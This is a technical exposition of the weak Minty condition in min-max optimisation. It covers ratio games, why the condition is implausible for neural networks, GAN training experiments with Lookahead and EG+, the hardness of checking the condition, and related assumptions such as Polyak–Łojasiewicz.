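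V(x, y) = ⟨x, Ry⟩/⟨x, Sy⟩.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), studied the case

R = [ −1, ε ; −ε, 0 ],  S = [ s, s ; 1, 1 ],

with ε and s between 0 and 1 and ε < (1 − s)/(2s). In the only Nash equilibrium, both players always choose their second action. They proved that no point satisfies the Minty condition. Diakonikolas and colleagues then set s = 1/2 and ε = 0.49 and noted that the weak Minty condition holds for this game, while cohypomonotonicity fails.

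We can check this by hand. Let p and q be the probabilities that the players choose their first actions, so that the solution is p = q = 0. Then

V = (0.49(p − q) − pq)/(1 − p/2),
⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ = (0.49(p + q − pq) − p²q/2)/(1 − p/2)².

The second expression is negative only in the corner where p and q both exceed 0.98. At p = q = 1, F is (−3.02, 2.98), the inner product is −0.04 and ‖F‖² is about 18. The weak Minty condition therefore holds with ρ ≈ 0.0022, and since L is about 8.8 on the square, ρL is about 0.02. Cohypomonotonicity would require ρ to be at least 0.48, more than four times 1/L.

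The game has constraints, and Pethick and colleagues point out that their constrained version of EG+ was the first method proven to converge in this setting.

The Minty condition fails here because the players' terms have different weights. For any ratio game, a short calculation gives

⟨∇x V(x, y), x − x*⟩ = (⟨x*, Sy⟩/⟨x, Sy⟩)·(V(x, y) − V(x*, y)),

and a similar formula holds for the second player. With equal weights, the two terms would add up to a multiple of V(x, y*) − V(x*, y), which is never negative at an equilibrium. At p = q = 1 the weights are 2 and 1. If we divide each player's term by its weight, the sum is non-negative in every ratio game.

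*Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (2023) introduces a generalised Minty property that the ratio game satisfies. It uses this property to analyse optimistic gradient methods for games in which one player controls how the state changes. In the example above, only the first player's action affects when the game stops.

This one instance does not show that ratio games satisfy the weak Minty condition in general. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich also generated a game at random in which the Minty inequality fails arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Extragradient with a step size of 0.01 still converged, but more slowly and with oscillations. They left open whether it converges on every ratio game.

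### Other proven cases, and neural networks

Interaction-dominant problems satisfy the weak Minty condition because they are cohypomonotone. Most other known examples are constructed test problems, such as GlobalForsaken and the linear test problem. The one-parameter GAN of Mescheder and colleagues satisfies the stronger Minty condition, because its operator g′(xy)·(y, −x) is always perpendicular to (x, y).

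Diakonikolas and colleagues also describe a general way to satisfy the condition. Suppose that

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −m‖z − z*‖²  and  ‖F(z)‖ ≥ μ‖z − z*‖

for some m ≥ 0 and μ > 0. Then the weak Minty condition holds with ρ = m/μ². But the second inequality rules out any other stationary point, and neural networks have many of them.

The weak Minty condition is implausible on a neural network's whole parameter space, partly because of symmetry. If we swap two neurons in the same layer, together with all their weights, the network computes the same function.

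Suppose that w satisfies the weak Minty inequality with ρ below 1/L, and let w′ be the same pair of networks with two neurons swapped. By symmetry, w′ satisfies the inequality too. The inequality is linear in z*, so every point v on the line segment from w to w′ also satisfies it. Now take a proximal step p = v − ηF(p) with η between ρ and 1/L. The inequality at p becomes

−η‖F(p)‖² ≥ −ρ‖F(p)‖²,

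which is possible only if F(p) = 0. Then p = v, so v is stationary. Every point on the segment is therefore stationary, and f is constant along it. In particular, the loss would stay the same if we replaced the two neurons by two copies of their average. For a trained network whose neurons do different things, this is generally false.

Deep networks usually have no finite L on the whole space, but the same argument works on a large enough ball around the origin. The condition could still hold in a smaller region that contains only one of the copies.

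### GAN experiments

Since nobody has proved the condition for GANs, the evidence there comes from training runs. Pethick, Xie and Cevher, in *Stable Nonconvex-Nonconcave Training via Linear Interpolation*, tested several methods motivated by the theory on CIFAR10. One was RAPP, which takes relaxed proximal steps computed by repeated substitution. Another was Lookahead, an existing method that takes τ steps with some base optimiser, from z to w, and then moves only a fraction λ of the way:

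z⁺ = (1 − λ)z + λw.

With τ = 2 and GDA as the base optimiser, a Lookahead step is the average of a GDA step and an EG+ step. Pethick, Xie and Cevher proved that this version converges on cohypomonotone problems with ρL up to 1/(3√3) ≈ 0.19, for suitable step sizes. With more inner steps, the method can fail to converge on such problems. If EG+ replaces GDA as the base optimiser, the guarantee holds for any τ and every ρL below 1/2.

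They trained the same architecture with each method and compared runs by the number of gradient computations. In the Adam experiments, the discriminator took five steps per generator step, and each method had five runs. In the GDA experiments, the discriminator took one step per generator step, and each method had three runs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

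| Base method | FID | FID with Lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | 21.04 ± 2.20 | 17.63 ± 0.65 |
| Extragradient with Adam | 18.23 ± 1.13 | 15.88 ± 0.67 |
| EG+ with Adam | 22.94 ± 1.93 | 17.86 ± 1.03 |
| GDA | 19.36 ± 0.08 | 16.87 ± 0.18 |
| Extragradient | 18.94 ± 0.60 | 16.91 ± 0.66 |
| EG+ | 19.35 ± 4.28 | 17.20 ± 0.44 |
| RAPP | 17.76 ± 0.82 | not tested |

Lookahead improved every base method, and RAPP beat GDA, extragradient and EG+ even though it made fewer updates for the same number of gradients. All five runs of plain Adam eventually diverged, and adding Lookahead prevented this. EG+, the method closest to the weak Minty theory, scored no better than GDA and made Adam worse.

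The large spread for EG+ comes from one run that appears to have got stuck at a poor solution. Without that run, the FID of EG+ is 16.88 ± 0.05, close to the Lookahead results. If the run settled at a second stationary point, it is a reason to doubt that the condition holds on the whole space, and it shows that the method can stop at a bad point.

Good scores do not show that the weak Minty condition holds, since the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the same paper, RAPP and Lookahead with GDA also reached the solution of the "forsaken" example of Hsieh and colleagues, where ρL is at least 5.9, far outside the range the theorems cover.

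The GAN experiments also differ from the theory in several ways:

- The generator and the discriminator minimised different losses, so the game was not strictly a min-max problem.
- The discriminator's hinge loss has kinks, where F jumps, so F has no finite L.
- The Lookahead runs with GDA used 5,000 inner steps, for which the convergence theorem does not hold.
- In the extragradient variant, each player used only the opponent's trial point. The standard version performed poorly with this loss.

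Finally, the scores come from the best point of each run and measure image quality, so they do not show whether ‖F‖ became small.

### Checking the condition

Checking directly whether a given problem satisfies the condition is hard in general. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that deciding whether a problem on a bounded convex set satisfies the Minty condition is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for a coNP-complete question would imply P = NP, which most researchers consider false.

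The hardness result holds even for two-player games in which each player's payoff is concave in that player's own choice, and even if we tolerate a constant error. Checking the weak condition for a given ρ is at least as hard, because ρ = 0 is a special case. For games written out as a full table of payoffs, an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time.

The short proof of a "no" is a list of weighted points zᵢ, such as the ellipsoid algorithm returns, for which the weighted average of ⟨F(zᵢ), w − zᵢ⟩ is positive for every permitted w. This average is linear in w, so one linear optimisation can check the proof. For example, if F(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, the points 1 and −1 with equal weights give the terms 1 − w and 1 + w, whose average is always 1.

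The same idea gives a lower bound on ρ in problems without constraints. Suppose that the weighted sum of the vectors F(zᵢ) is zero for some weights λᵢ. If we add up the weak Minty inequalities with these weights, z* cancels, which leaves

ρ ≥ −Σλᵢ⟨F(zᵢ), zᵢ⟩ / Σλᵢ‖F(zᵢ)‖².

For f = −x² + 5xy − y², F is (0, −4.2) at (1, 0.4) and (0, 4.2) at (−1, −0.4), so the two values cancel. The resulting lower bound on ρ is 1.68/17.64 = 2/21, which is the smallest ρ for which f satisfies the weak Minty condition. In large networks, however, the gradients from a training run are unlikely to cancel exactly, as this bound requires.

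In low dimensions, we don't have to check the condition before trying to solve a problem, because the ellipsoid algorithm quickly returns either an approximate Stampacchia solution or a proof that the Minty condition fails. Each task is hard on its own, since finding such a solution is PPAD-complete and deciding whether such a proof exists is NP-complete. Finding a Minty solution takes on the order of 2^d evaluations of F in the worst case, even if we know that one exists.

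The condition need not hold everywhere for EG+ to work, because the proof uses it only at the trial points, and these stay no farther from z* than twice the starting point's distance. But nobody knows z* or that distance in advance, so this can explain a run's success only afterwards.

After a run has converged to some point ẑ, one could compute

−⟨F(z̄), z̄ − ẑ⟩/‖F(z̄)‖²

at every trial point z̄. If the largest value is below γ/2, where γ ≤ 1/L is the trial step, the proof applies to this run for small enough α. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a GAN or an adversarially trained classifier.

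### What the stationary point is worth

Suppose now that the condition holds and EG+ finds z*. The condition limits how much a player could gain by leaving it. Let the first player move a distance r in some direction while the second stays put. At distance t from z*, the slope of f in that direction is ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩/t. Since ‖F(z)‖ ≤ Lt, the weak Minty condition makes this slope at least −ρL²t. Adding up the slopes from 0 to r gives

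f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*) − ½ρL²r²,

and the same argument shows that the second player can gain at most ½ρL²r². At an arbitrary stationary point, Lipschitz continuity alone gives the limit ½Lr², so the weak Minty condition reduces it by the factor ρL. If ρ = 0, neither player can gain anything, so every Minty solution is a saddle point. If ρ > 0, the players may be able to gain, and in the linear test problem they can gain exactly as much as the bound allows.

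The next table lists several problems in order of ρL. For each, it shows whether a player could gain by leaving the solution alone.

| Problem | ρL | First player could gain | Second player could gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio game, s = 1/2, ε = 0.49 | 0.02 | no | no |
| xy + 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4), within 2.6 of the origin | 0.24 | no | yes |
| Linear test problem, ρ = 0.3 and L = 1 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
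| GlobalForsaken | 0.36 | no | no |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | 0.67 | yes | no |

The size of ρL does not determine whether the solution is good. GlobalForsaken is farther from the Minty condition than the linear test problem, yet its solution is a Nash equilibrium. Its objective is xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), where

ψ(z) = z²(1/3 − z²/3 + 2z⁴/21),

and the expression in brackets is never below 1/24. Therefore f(x, 0) = ψ(x) ≥ 0 and f(0, y) = −ψ(y) ≤ 0, so neither player can do better than at the origin. In the linear test problem, by contrast, the origin is the worst point for each player when the other stays there. In the perturbed xy game, the second player could gain 0.025 by moving from y = 0 to y = 1.

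In the last row, the origin is still a local minimax point, which is a sensible solution if the first player moves first.

EG+ may also stop at a stationary point other than z*. For example, a single player minimising x⁴/4 − 2x³/3 + x²/2 has F(x) = x(x − 1)². The product xF(x) is never negative, so 0 is a Minty solution and the global minimum. But F(1) = 0 as well, and EG+ with small steps started from x = 2 converges to 1, where the function is 1/12 above its minimum. We therefore have to check separately whether the point EG+ finds is a good solution, for example by computing each player's own curvature there.

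### Other assumptions

Some other assumptions also make min-max problems solvable, and several of them say more about the quality of the solution.

If f is concave in y, the second player's problem is an ordinary concave maximisation. Algorithms can then look for a stationary point of the function max_y f(x, y), where the second player is at a true maximum. This covers problems in which y is a set of weights on a fixed list of losses, but a GAN's objective is generally not concave in the discriminator's parameters. Concavity in y does not imply the weak Minty condition. For example, −cos x is concave in y because it does not depend on y, but it has no weak Minty solution on the whole line.

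A function h satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality if, for some μ > 0,

‖∇h(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(h(x) − min h) for every x.

If a function satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, every stationary point is a global minimum. If f satisfies the inequality in x for every y, and −f satisfies it in y for every x, then every stationary point of f is a saddle point. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich cite a 2020 result by Junchi Yang and others that a version of alternating GDA converges exponentially fast under this two-sided condition. The function xy does not satisfy the condition, because for y ≠ 0 it has no minimum over x. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the Polyak–Łojasiewicz and weak Minty conditions bound f in opposite directions. The first limits how much worse a point can be than the optimum, whereas the second limits how much better it can be than z*.

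The ratio game does not satisfy the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition either, but it satisfies a weaker one called gradient dominance. By the identity for ratio games above, if a player can gain by moving alone, some direction improves their payoff immediately, so every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. For smooth problems of this kind, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved that noisy GDA finds a near-optimal x if the learning rate for x is much smaller than the one for y. The guarantee covers the average error over all iterates. For accuracy ε, it uses learning rates of order ε⁸ for x and ε⁴ for y. With ε = 0.1, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, up to constants.

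Under hidden monotonicity, the operator is monotone in the players' outputs but not in their parameters. An example is the hidden bilinear game (σ(x) − ½)(σ(y) − ½), which is uv in the outputs u = σ(x) − ½ and v = σ(y) − ½. In x and y, the weak Minty condition fails for every ρ, because as x grows with y > 0 fixed, ⟨F(z), z⟩/‖F(z)‖² approaches −2y/σ′(y), which has no lower bound as y grows. If we divide the players' gradients by σ′(x)² and σ′(y)² respectively, u and v follow continuous-time gradient descent-ascent on uv. In a real GAN, the map from parameters to outputs is far more complicated.

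Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoid Minty-type conditions altogether. They minimise the gap function

g(x) = max over permitted y of ⟨F(x), x − y⟩ − ‖x − y‖²/(2λ), with λ > 0,

which is never negative and is zero exactly at the Stampacchia solutions. They proved fast convergence from suitable starting points under additional assumptions. For linear F (plus a constant), they also give a method that does not need a good starting point.

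One of their examples is F(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, which has no Minty solution. With λ = 1, the gap function has local maxima at x = ±2/3, so a descent method with small steps converges to 0 if it starts between them and to 1 or −1 if it starts outside them. The player is minimising −x²/2, so 0 is the worst point on the interval.
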